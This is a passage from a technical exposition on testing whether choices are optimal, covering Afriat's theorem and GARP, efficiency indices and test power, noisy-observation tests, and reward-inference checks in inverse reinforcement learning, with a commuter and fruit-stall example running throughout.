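In the third statement, known as Afriat's inequalities, $u_i$ is the utility of bundle $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is how much she values a little more money when she chooses that bundle. For the two visits to the stall, the inequalities require $u_2 \le u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding these gives $\lambda_1+\lambda_2 \le 0$, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

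The first statement implies GARP by the argument from the fruit stall. In a chain of revealed preferences, the first bundle has at least as much utility as the last. If the first bundle was cheaper when she bought the last, she could have bought the first and a little more of everything, which she would have preferred, so her purchase was not optimal.

Proving that GARP implies the inequalities is harder. Krishnamurthy does so for the case in which no other bundle costs exactly what she spent. There must be some occasion on which she could not have afforded any of the other bundles. Otherwise one could start at any purchase and keep moving to a bundle she could have bought instead until the path returned to an earlier purchase, forming a cycle that GARP rules out. Krishnamurthy sets that purchase aside and repeats the argument on the rest until one purchase remains, then adds the purchases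 back in reverse order. Each gets a $u$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities of those already added, and a $\lambda$ large enough to satisfy its own. Such a $\lambda$ exists because the bundles already added all cost more than she spent on that occasion.

The inequalities in turn give a utility function,

$$U(x) = \min_i\big\{u_i + \lambda_i\,p_i\cdot(x-x_i)\big\}.$$

By this formula, any bundle she could afford on occasion $i$ has utility at most $u_i$, and the inequalities ensure that $x_i$ has utility exactly $u_i$. The function is continuous and concave, so the fourth statement holds, and the first follows from it. A finite list of purchases under ordinary budgets therefore cannot refute concavity or continuity separately from optimality.

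Suppose another shopper buys $(3,1)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$ at prices $(2,1)$. Each bundle costs 5 but would have cost 7 on the other day, so neither was within budget when the shopper bought the other, and the two choices are consistent. Setting both $u$'s to 0 and both $\lambda$'s to 1 gives the utility function $\min(a+2b,\ 2a+b)-5$ for $a$ kilos of apples and $b$ of pears. Many other functions fit equally well, since any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices.

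The analyst can still predict her next purchase by finding which purchases would keep the whole record consistent with GARP. If both fruits cost 1 and she spends 4, then to stay consistent she must buy between one and three kilos of apples and spend the rest on pears. If she bought more than three kilos of apples, she would be choosing that bundle over $(3,1)$, even though it was cheaper than $(3,1)$ on the day she chose $(3,1)$.

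### Checking for cycles

To test GARP on $N$ purchases, a computer first makes a table that links purchase $i$ to purchase $j$ if the consumer could have afforded $x_j$ when she bought $x_i$. Warshall's algorithm then adds the indirect links by taking each purchase $k$ in turn and linking $i$ to $j$ whenever $i$ is linked to $k$ and $k$ to $j$. Finally, the computer looks for violations, which are pairs where $i$ is linked to $j$ but $x_i$ was strictly cheaper than $x_j$ when she bought $x_j$. The number of steps grows as $N^3$, so 25 purchases take about 16,000 steps and a thousand take about a billion.

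Instead of checking for cycles, the analyst can use a linear program to test whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. The program has $N^2$ constraints and $2N$ unknowns. The analyst can require every $\lambda_i$ to be at least 1, because multiplying all the $u$'s and $\lambda$'s by the same positive number preserves the inequalities. Checking for cycles is enough to determine whether the choices are consistent with maximising a utility function, but the linear program also gives the $u$'s and $\lambda$'s needed to construct one.

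### How serious a violation is

One careless purchase can make a long record fail GARP, so economists also measure how far the record is from passing. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. A chosen bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the record has no contradictions.

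For the commuter's two visits to the stall, the index is 0.8. Each alternative would have cost 4 out of her budget of 5, so at any $e$ above 0.8 both comparisons show a strict preference, and these preferences contradict each other. At 0.8 each alternative would use up the whole reduced budget, so neither comparison shows a strict preference. Her purchases are therefore consistent with an increasing utility function if we allow that she may have wasted up to 20 per cent of her money each day.

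The index has the same purpose as the smallest gap in the previous section, but it does not depend on an arbitrary normalisation of the reward. It compares amounts of money, which stay the same whatever unit the analyst uses to weigh the fruit.

However, the index can hide a large mistake. Removing one comparison breaks a cycle, so a cycle scores 0.99 if one alternative would have cost 99 per cent of the budget and the other 50 per cent. Other measures score the same two visits differently.

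| Measure | Definition | Commuter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | Largest common fraction of the budgets that removes the contradictions | 0.8 |
| Varian index | The same, but with a separate fraction for each purchase, averaged | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP | 0.5 |
| Minimal cost index | Cheapest set of comparisons to ignore, as a share of all spending | 0.1 |
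| Money pump | Profit from trading with her around the cycle | 2 |

The money pump works by buying each bundle at the prices where it costs 4 and selling it to her at the prices where she pays 5. As Krishnamurthy notes, computing the Varian, Houtman–Maks or minimal cost index is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large records. The efficiency index needs only repeated checks of GARP at different values of $e$. (Some economists report the lowest of Varian's fractions instead of their average, which would make the commuter's score 0.8, so published scores with this name may not be comparable.)

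### Whether random choices would pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of optimality if someone who chose at random would probably pass too. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring this by simulation. The analyst generates many simulated shoppers who face the same budgets as the real one but pick a point uniformly at random on each budget line. The test's power is the proportion of these shoppers who violate GARP.

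In the stall example, a random shopper who spends 5 at Monday's prices has a one-in-three chance of picking a bundle that would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday. The chance is the same that a bundle bought for 5 on Tuesday would have cost less on Monday. A violation requires both, so the power of the test is $1/9$, and about 89 per cent of random shoppers would pass.

More visits can greatly increase the test's power. If a random shopper visits the stall $n$ times at each set of prices, the power is $\big(1-(2/3)^n\big)^2$, which is about 75 per cent for five visits at each and 97 per cent for ten. But more visits don't help if the prices stay the same and only her spending changes, because the budget lines are then parallel. For any two days, she can't have passed over the other day's bundle when it was cheaper on both, so a record of any length will pass the test.

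Random choice is an unrealistically crude alternative to optimising, and a test that easily detects it may miss subtler mistakes, but it is still useful as a null hypothesis. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the person behaves randomly, which it represents with permutations, and counting only evidence against this assumption in favour of approximate optimality. A shopper then no longer passes by default when the record of their choices is short and uninformative.

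### A large experiment in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested whether the choices of 1,182 adults satisfied GARP. The adults came from a Dutch online survey panel designed to represent the population. Each person completed 25 rounds. In every round, the computer drew a random line on a graph, and the person chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line determined how many red points the person gave up for each additional blue point. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each person received a quarter of a euro for each point earned in one randomly chosen round.

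This design suits the test because the budgets are known, they cross one another often, and the stakes are real money. None of the 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated satisfied GARP, so the test had the highest possible power on Bronars's measure.

| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share above 0.925 | More than half | About 5 per cent |
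| Share with no violations | 22.8 per cent | None |

Applied strictly, the test rejects optimality for 77 per cent of the participants, although most of them chose far more consistently than if they had chosen at random. On average, 22 of a person's 25 choices were consistent with one another. Varian suggested treating a score of 0.95 as close enough to optimal, and 45.2 per cent of participants exceeded that. However, Choi and colleagues point out that theory provides no natural threshold.

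The scores also seem to reflect something outside the experiment. Among households whose main financial decision-maker took part, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics. Some unmeasured difference between the households could explain this correlation, although adding further controls changed it little.

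A participant can score perfectly and still choose badly. Suppose a budget line allows at most 50 blue points or 100 red points, and a participant puts everything into the blue account. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so she has an even chance of 50 points or nothing when she could have had the same chance of 100. If she chooses all blue in every round, her choices satisfy GARP perfectly, because they are consistent with valuing only blue points. Choi and colleagues found that 29 participants almost always put everything into the same account.

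To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's record, with the colours exchanged. Someone who cares only about the money should be indifferent between a bundle and its mirror image, so the combined record should also satisfy GARP. The all-blue choice of 50 points and its mirror image contradict each other, with an efficiency index of 0.5. Across all participants, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower average depends on the extra assumption that people do not care about colour, which seems safe here but could not be established from their choices alone.

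### Choices observed with noise

Suppose a researcher watches the fruit stall from across the street and estimates the weights by eye. An estimation error could make an optimal shopper appear to violate GARP, so the researcher needs to know how large a violation the errors alone could produce. Krishnamurthy's work on radars includes a test for this case.

Let $\bar x_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$ be the observed bundle, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The test finds the smallest $T \ge 0$ for which some numbers $u_i$ and $\lambda_i>0$ satisfy

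$$u_j \le u_i + \lambda_i\big[p_i\cdot(\bar x_j-\bar x_i) + T\big]$$

for every pair of observations. The result, $T^*$, is an amount of money. It shows how much the analyst would have to relax each comparison of costs to make the observed record consistent. The unknowns $\lambda_i$ and $T$ multiply each other, so this is not a linear program, but it becomes one for any fixed $T$, and a computer can search over values of $T$. For the commuter's two visits, taken at face value, $T^*$ is 1. This is the 20 per cent of her budget that the efficiency index identified.

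The analyst compares $T^*$ with the largest distortion that the errors could have caused in any comparison,

$$M = \max_{i\ne j}\; p_i\cdot(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j).$$

The actual errors are unknown, but if their distribution is known, a computer can draw many sets of errors from it and calculate $M$ for each. The test rejects optimality if the proportion of simulated values of $M$ above $T^*$ is at most a chosen level $\gamma$, such as 5 per cent.

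This limits false rejections because an optimal shopper's true bundles satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Replacing the true bundles with the observed ones changes each comparison of costs by at most $M$, so relaxing the comparisons by $M$ is enough, and $T^*$ cannot be larger than $M$. The test rejects only if $T^*$ is in the top $\gamma$ of the distribution of $M$. For an optimal shopper, $M$ would then have to be in that top part as well, which happens with probability at most $\gamma$. (The argument needs a small repair. $M$ can be negative and $T^*$ cannot, so the analyst should count negative values of $M$ as zero and count simulated values that equal $T^*$ as well as those above it.)

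Krishnamurthy also claims the converse, that if $T^* \le M$, the true choices must have been optimal. Krishnamurthy states this step in the proof without arguing for it, and the fruit stall provides a counterexample. Suppose the researcher overestimates Monday's apples by one kilo and gets everything else right. The observed bundles are $(2,2)$ and $(2,1)$. Monday's apparent bundle would have cost 6 on Tuesday, when the commuter spent 5, so the contradiction disappears and $T^*$ is 0. The error makes $M$ equal to 1, so $T^* \le M$ even though her true purchases violate GARP.

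The bound on false rejections still holds, because it uses only the step from optimality to $T^* \le M$. But an error can hide a real violation as easily as it can create an apparent one, so passing the test does not establish optimality. In the fruit stall example, suppose the errors in the four weights are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst tests at the 5 per cent level. The test detects the commuter's violation about 77 per cent of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kilos, but less than 2 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.2 kilos.

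### Choosing the budgets

An analyst who can set the prices can reduce false acceptances by choosing them well. Krishnamurthy calls these prices "probes". In his radar example, the probes are deliberate manoeuvres by the aircraft the radar is tracking.

At the fruit stall, the best prices for detecting random shoppers depend on how accurately the analyst observes the weights. With prices of 1 and 2, reversed on the second day, 11 per cent of random shoppers violate GARP. With prices of 1 and 1.1, 23 per cent do, but the violations are smaller, because the efficiency index cannot fall below 0.91, whereas at the original prices it could fall to 0.5. The closer prices therefore detect more random shoppers if the analyst observes the weights exactly, but if the observations are noisy, most of these small violations will be indistinguishable from measurement error.

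Krishnamurthy's method searches for good prices by trial and error. At each step, it shifts every price slightly up or down at random, estimates the rate of false acceptances at those prices and at prices shifted the opposite way, and then adjusts the prices in the direction that lowers the rate. It needs only these two estimates per step, however many prices there are, but it may settle on prices that are better than similar ones without being the best overall.

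To estimate how often the test misses a mistake, the analyst also needs examples of people or machines making one, which in practice means assuming a model of how a suboptimal agent would respond to each set of prices. Prices that expose random choices well may be poor at exposing a habit such as always buying the same fruit.

### Constraints the analyst has to know

An unknown constraint can make an optimal person fail. Suppose the commuter's bag holds only three kilos. Both her bundles weigh exactly three kilos, so although the alternative would have been cheaper each day, she could not have used the savings to carry more fruit. If she simply wants as much fruit as possible and doesn't care which kind, both purchases were optimal. (This assumes that she has no other use for the money.)

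Forges and Minelli's version of Afriat's theorem covers such cases. The budget can be any known limit that tightens continuously as the amounts increase, and an analyst can combine several limits by using the tightest one for each bundle. With the bag included, the commuter's purchases satisfy GARP. The check for cycles stays the same, but the resulting utility function need not be concave.

For a machine, working out the constraint may be most of the task. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) remark in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* that a budget is obvious in economics but has to be formulated for a radar. In one of their applications, a radar divides its time among several targets. The "price" of a target is how precisely the radar can already predict its position, and the "budget" is a limit on the average precision. If the radar's designers had a different limit in mind, a violation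 of GARP might only show that the analyst assumed the wrong budget. A second limit is that the shares of time cannot add up to more than one.

The test also assumes that one set of tastes produced the whole record. Suppose the commuter eats only apples and her partner eats only pears, and she spends 1 on apples and 4 on pears on Monday, then 4 on apples and 1 on pears on Tuesday. Each person gets the best fruit their share of the money can buy, but their combined purchases are the ones that violate GARP. Krishnamurthy describes a group test that checks whether the purchases can be divided so that each member's share satisfies GARP, and these purchases would pass it.

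The assumption that people want more of every good is weaker than it looks, because the analyst can redefine an undesirable outcome as a good, for example by counting minutes of driving saved instead of minutes driven. The assumption also excludes the trivial reward, because a constant utility does not increase with the amount of any good. It fails if a person can have enough of everything. Someone who wants exactly one apple may choose optimally and still leave most of her budget unspent.

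Most demonstrations lack the varied constraints that the test needs to detect violations. If someone chooses from the same budget every day and always spends all of it, her choices all cost the same, so she never passes over a cheaper bundle and cannot violate GARP. The commuter's route choices suit the test even less, because she has no fixed sum to divide among the routes and the roads are the same each day. For a sequential task like hers, the linear program from the previous section is a better test if the analyst knows her policy and the environment.

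## Testing noisy and limited demonstrations

Demonstrations show only part of a person's policy, often with errors. An analyst who treats them as the whole policy may conclude that the behaviour is suboptimal because of a recording error or, in driving data, chance events on the road.

### How one stray action can empty the feasible set

An exact test requires all the actions a person takes in a state to be equally good, and at least as good as any action they don't take. Under the conditions in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each new action in the record therefore turns an inequality into an equation. This holds even for rare actions. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the set of feasible rewards depends on whether the person ever takes an action, not on how often.

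Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 200 mornings, but on one of them her phone misreads its position and records the ring road. The motorway beats the ring road by seven minutes however much she dislikes jams, so no reward in her class makes the two roads equally good. That one faulty record empties the feasible set. (A real wrong turn would do the same, but then the rejection would be correct.)

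Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give a geometric version of the test for rewards that are weighted sums of features. At each step of the task, they compare the features of the actions the expert takes with those of the actions the expert passes over. If no step has a plane that separates the two groups, only the zero reward fits. A misrecorded action can easily end up in the wrong group and leave no separating plane.

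A small sample makes the test too lenient because it leaves out conditions the reward should have to meet, but it does not by itself cause false rejections. If the person is optimal, the records are accurate and the analyst knows the transition probabilities, every recorded action is optimal, so the true reward always passes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to learn the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even for a deterministic expert and linear rewards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with rare actions by assuming a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses. If that minimum is 10 per cent, 29 visits to a state give at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing any given action the expert uses there.

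Sampling error becomes a serious problem when the analyst first fits a statistical model to the sample, because such a model usually gives every action some probability. An exact test would then require every action to be optimal, which leaves only trivial rewards. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that errors in the reward arise where the estimated policy gives positive probability to actions the expert did not take. For an exact test, the analyst should use the recorded actions rather than the model's probabilities.

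Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also leave the set of compatible rewards empty, especially if the analyst excludes ties by requiring the chosen action to beat the others by some margin. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where some reward achieves the margin in the true environment but none does in the estimated one.

### Setting a tolerance

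The analyst can measure the smallest gap and ask how large a gap bad luck could produce, instead of asking whether the feasible set is empty. Suppose the commuter cares only about minutes and takes the motorway on 20 mornings. She should meet about four jams but meets seven, so her trips average 30.5 minutes instead of 26. An analyst who estimates her return from the recorded times will find a gap of 4.5 minutes, although she took the best road every day.

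A confidence bound gives a tolerance that requires little knowledge of the environment. If a trip's length can vary by at most $B$ minutes, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $N$ independent trips exceeds its expected value by

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

or more with probability at most $\delta$. With $B = 30$, $N = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance is 8.2 minutes. If the class contains many rewards, $B$ has to cover the widest range of returns that any of them allows. But the bound does not have to hold for all of them at once, because the smallest gap is never larger than the gap under the person's true reward.

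Simulation gives a tighter tolerance if the analyst knows how often the motorway jams. An optimal driver meets eight or more jams in 20 mornings only 3 per cent of the time, so the analyst can reject optimality when the gap exceeds 4.5 minutes, and the commuter narrowly passes. With the same knowledge, the analyst could do better still by ignoring the recorded times and using only the commuter's choice of road, since the gap is then zero however many jams she meets.

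Lazzati and colleagues propose a similar change for IRL in general. They grade each reward by its compatibility with the demonstrations instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In linear environments, the number of samples their algorithm needs does not depend on the number of states. They assume the expert is optimal, but an analyst who doubts this can reject optimality if even the most compatible reward falls outside the tolerance.

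The soft version of noisy rationality needs a different tolerance because its conditions are equations in the logarithms of the action probabilities. With 100 visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated logarithm is about 0.1 for an action with a probability of 50 per cent, but about 1 for an action with a probability of 1 per cent. If an action was never recorded, its estimated logarithm is minus infinity, so here the analyst does have to smooth the estimates. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* replaces the exact equations with a set of rewards that allows for estimation error at a chosen confidence level.

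### Inferring the reward and β together

Noisy rationality gives every action some probability, so a stray action no longer rules out every reward. The analyst can instead ask how much noise the best explanation requires. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this into a test for robots that learn from people. Their robot starts with a list of features and infers the feature weights $\theta$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$ at the same time. A demonstrated path $x$ with total features $\Phi(x)$ has probability

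$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')\big)}.$$

The minus sign is there because $\theta\cdot\Phi$ is a cost. Since only the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$ affects behaviour, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of $\theta$ at one, which makes values of $\beta$ comparable across values of $\theta$. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$, they conclude that none of the available rewards explains the demonstration. They suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated paths. To keep the calculation manageable, they used 19 weight vectors, nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sampled paths instead of every possible path.

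Twelve people then guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
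| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No, but some paths also avoided the laptop | High β for avoiding the laptop on those paths, low β on the others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes, but people found it hard to demonstrate well | Unclear from one demonstration, correct weights from all 12 |

In the third task, the robot confidently inferred the wrong reward because a feature it knew happened to vary with the one people cared about. In the fourth task, by contrast, most people looked noisy because they lowered the cup gradually. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped the cup straight to table height and then moved it sideways. Pooling demonstrations from several people can also lower $\beta$. In the laptop task, two careless demonstrations helped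 bring the most probable value down to about 1 for the group, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues judged these results from the inferred probabilities and did not report how often a fixed threshold would raise a false alarm.

They also studied corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it is moving. Here they estimated $\beta$ by comparing the actual push $u$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

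$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who pushes the arm straight down is lowering the cup efficiently, so the estimate is high. Someone who is trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it a little, but as a way of lowering it the push is inefficient, and the estimate is low. In a trial with 12 new people, the estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature ($p = 0.0017$).

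A user study with 12 participants tested whether these estimates help the robot learn. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Every participant tried one version of the robot with a fixed $\beta$ and another that estimated $\beta$ and learned less from pushes it could not explain. Bobu and colleagues showed participants which path to teach, so they could measure the robot's error against a known target.

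| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the final path's features | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$ ($p = 0.0046$), but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task. (The degrees of freedom printed for the first result would give a $p$ of about 0.02, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) The study is good evidence that a robot does less harm if it learns little from input it cannot explain. But the participants were told what to teach, so the study did not test whether the method can find mistakes in people's own choices.

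Bobu and colleagues note that when the reward class is rich, some reward will usually explain a demonstration fairly well, so the robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. Only a larger and more varied set of demonstrations can reduce this risk. They also note that their method cannot distinguish a reward class that lacks the true reward from a person whose choices don't fit the noisy-rationality model.

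### Why β alone is not enough

A low $\beta$ can come from a person who chooses almost at random or from a consistent person whose choices fit the model badly. Options $A$, $B$ and $C$ again have features $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1,1)$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In 20 choices, someone picks $C$ 18 times and $A$ and $B$ once each.

In the exact test, the smallest gap for $C$ under these weights was 1. None of these weights can give $C$ a probability above one-third, and raising $\beta$ above zero worsens the fit. So the fitted $\beta$ is 0, which predicts that this person chooses $C$ a third of the time, but they choose it 90 per cent of the time.

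The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the choices fit if the analyst lets the three probabilities take any values:

$$2\big[18\ln 0.9 + 2\ln 0.05 + 20\ln 3\big] \approx 28.2.$$

The analyst cannot look this number up in the usual tables, because the weights cannot be negative and the estimate lies on the boundary at $\beta = 0$, where the weights have no effect on the choices. The usual count would give zero degrees of freedom, since the model has two free parameters, one weight and $\beta$, and three probabilities that sum to one also have two free values.

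Simulation avoids the problem. The analyst draws 20 choices from the fitted model, which here gives each option probability one-third, refits the model, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. In large samples, the statistic would exceed about 3.4 only 5 per cent of the time. With 20 choices, it reaches 28.2 only if $C$ comes up at least 18 times, which happens in about one record in four million. An analyst who ran 10,000 simulations would probably never see a value that high, and could report only that the $p$-value is about 1 in 10,000 or less.

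The next table compares this record with two others.

| Choices of A, B and C | Fitted β | Predicted share of C | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 1, 1 | 1.45 | 5 per cent | 0 |
| 6, 6, 8 | 0 | 33 per cent | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 18 | 0 | 33 per cent | 28.2 |

An exact test rejects all three records, because each includes all three options and no allowed weights make the options tie. The fitted $\beta$ separates the first record from the other two, but only the likelihood-ratio statistic separates the person who picks almost at random from the one who nearly always picks $C$. With non-negative weights, the last person's choices can only be modelled as frequent mistakes. The model is wrong to exclude negative weights here, since a weight of $-0.5$ on each feature and a $\beta$ of 2.9 would reproduce this person's consistent choices exactly.

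### Comparing predictions with behaviour

The same method, called a predictive check, works for whole trajectories. The analyst fits the reward and $\beta$, chooses a statistic that would reveal a poor fit, and simulates many sets of demonstrations from the fitted model, with the same starting states and number of trips as the real ones. If the real value of the statistic is more extreme than nearly all the simulated values, the model fails. The analyst should refit the model to each simulated set, because the real value comes from a model fitted to the real data. Without refitting, the simulated sets usually appear to fit worse than they should, so the check misses real failures.

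**Held-out choices.** The analyst can fit the model to some demonstrations and score its predictions of the others by log loss. For the person who nearly always picks $C$, the fitted model has an average loss of 1.10 per choice, while the true frequencies would give 0.39. A high loss does not by itself show that the model is wrong. If the commuter takes the motorway with probability 0.73 each morning, even the correct model has an expected loss of 0.58, so the analyst should compare the model's score with its scores on choices simulated from it. Holding out whole trips is best, because a driver's choices within a trip may share a cause such as bad weather. If several people provided the demonstrations, holding out whole people also tests whether one reward fits them all.

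A model can fit well overall even if it is wrong in individual states, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose the model predicts that the commuter will take the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings, wet or dry, but the commuter takes it on 95 of 100 dry mornings and 51 of 100 wet ones. The predicted total is exactly right, but the count for each type of morning is about five standard errors from its prediction.

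Noisy rationality assumes that mistakes in the same state are independent, so repeated deviations should not follow a pattern. The commuter who takes the back road every Friday takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings, and a $\beta$ of 0.35 reproduces that figure. After five weeks, she has taken the back road on five of 25 mornings. If those trips were random mistakes, the chance that all five would fall on Fridays is 1 in 53,130. An analyst who noticed the pattern only after looking at the data should allow for the other weekdays, which raises the chance to about 1 in 10,600. Simulation makes this correction automatically if the statistic is the largest number of deviations on any one weekday.

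The commuter who believes the motorway jams every other morning would pass all these checks as long as the roads stay the same. But suppose jams become half as common and she does not notice. The fitted model, with its penalty of 45 minutes per jam, predicts that she will take the motorway on 65 per cent of mornings, while she still takes it on 22 per cent.

### Testing one reward across environments

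Under the soft version of noisy rationality, an unrestricted reward class can fail only if the analyst compares at least two environments. Written out in full, the condition that Rolland and colleagues use for a shared reward is

$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v^1 - (I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v^2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\pi^2_a - \log\pi^1_a\big) \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $P^i_a$ contains the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $\log\pi^i_a$ lists the logarithm of that action's probability in each state, and $v^1$ and $v^2$ are the unknown values of the states. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are the $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns described earlier. Rolland and colleagues assume that a shared reward exists and use the equations to find it. A tester drops that assumption and measures the residual, which is whatever difference between the two sides remains after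 choosing the best $v^1$ and $v^2$.

With estimated policies, the residual is never exactly zero. The analyst can fit one reward to both sets of demonstrations, fit a separate unrestricted policy to each set, and compare the fits with a likelihood ratio. If the reward is shared, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to $nk$ minus the rank of the equations. For smaller samples, the analyst can estimate the statistic's distribution by simulating both sets of demonstrations from the shared reward. Neither method needs the value of $\beta$, because a common $\beta$ only rescales the right-hand side of the equations.

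The number of conditions depends heavily on the number of actions. With two actions, $n$ states and a rank of $2n-1$, two environments give only one condition, however large $n$ is. A third environment can raise this to $n+1$. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, leaving 55 conditions to test.

Even then, the test may need a lot of data. In the earlier example of three years with different jam rates, the model implied that a commuter who took the motorway on 70 per cent of mornings in the first year and 60 per cent in the second would take it on 28 per cent in the third. With 200 mornings a year, a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the model only if the third figure is below about 8 per cent or above about 64 per cent, because projecting from two similar years magnifies their sampling errors. The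 test is much more sensitive to the middle year. If she takes the motorway on 70 per cent of mornings in the first year and 28 per cent in the third, a second-year figure below 51 per cent or above 68 per cent is enough to reject the model.

Errors in the transition probabilities can also create a residual. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank, and therefore the number of conditions. They give a check that applies when the error in every estimated transition matrix is at most $\epsilon$. The true rank is then $2n-1$ if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated equations exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor. The simulations should also include errors in the transition probabilities.

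An analyst with only one environment can run a similar test by restricting the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the soft model gives $nk$ equations in $n+d$ unknowns. With ten states, three actions and two features, that leaves at least 18 conditions that the policy must satisfy. A task with a deadline allows another test, because a person's policy can change as the deadline approaches even if her reward does not. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* works backwards from the deadline and finds the longest period that a single reward can explain before another is needed. This can show whether one reward explains the whole task, but the test needs a tolerance for sampling error, or every small fluctuation in the estimated policy would look like a change of reward.

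The test across environments also assumes that $\beta$ stays the same. If the commuter moves to a new city and chooses her route more carefully there, her two policies may leave a residual even though her reward has not changed. The analyst can give each city its own $\beta$, but this removes one of the conditions available for the test, and with two actions and two environments there may be only one to begin with.

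## Using preference information to expose suboptimal behaviour

The commuter's daily choice of the back road does not show whether she dislikes jams enough to justify it. Asking her is the obvious way to find out, but many natural questions could not reveal a mistake whatever she answered, and some answers that seem to reveal a mistake do not.

### Preferring an alternative that was available

Suppose an analyst asks the commuter to compare two versions of her next hundred morning drives. In the first, every drive takes 30 minutes. In the second, about 80 drives are clear and take 20 minutes, and about 20 hit a jam and take 50 minutes. If she strictly prefers the second, she prefers the motorway policy to the one she follows, so her gap is positive under her true reward, whatever that reward is. This shows directly that her behaviour is suboptimal, without requiring features, a reward class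 or a linear program.

The wording of the question matters because if the analyst just asks which road she prefers, and she believes that the motorway jams every other morning, she will name the back road. Her answer would be based on the same false belief as her driving.

A direct refutation also depends on four conditions:

- She could have followed the alternative. Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick may prefer a smoother path than the one she demonstrated, but she did not choose badly if her hands cannot produce it.
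- Both policies start from the same situation.
- The alternative uses only information she had. "Take the motorway except when it is about to jam" averages 22 minutes and beats all three roads, but she cannot foresee the jams.
- She judges both policies by the reward she was supposed to be optimising. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, mention evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Being driven may simply feel different from driving, in which case their own driving could still be optimal for them.

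### Answers that conflict with the behaviour only through the reward

A comparison can refute optimality even if the person never demonstrated either item and could not have chosen either. In the earlier example, the options had features $A=(4,0)$, $B=(0,4)$ and $C=(1,1)$, and the person chose $C$. Let the weights now take any sign. For $C$ to be at least as good as $A$ and $B$, the weights must satisfy

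$$w_2 \ge 3w_1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 \ge 3w_2.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_1+w_2 \le 0$. Now suppose she says she prefers $(3,3)$ to $(2,2)$. This means $w_1+w_2>0$, so no weights fit both her answer and the optimality of $C$.

If she instead says that she prefers $A$ to $B$, $C$ could still be the best option. Her answer implies only that $w_1>w_2$, and the weights $(-1,-2)$ satisfy this while making $C$ best.

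Several answers can refute optimality together when each is harmless alone.

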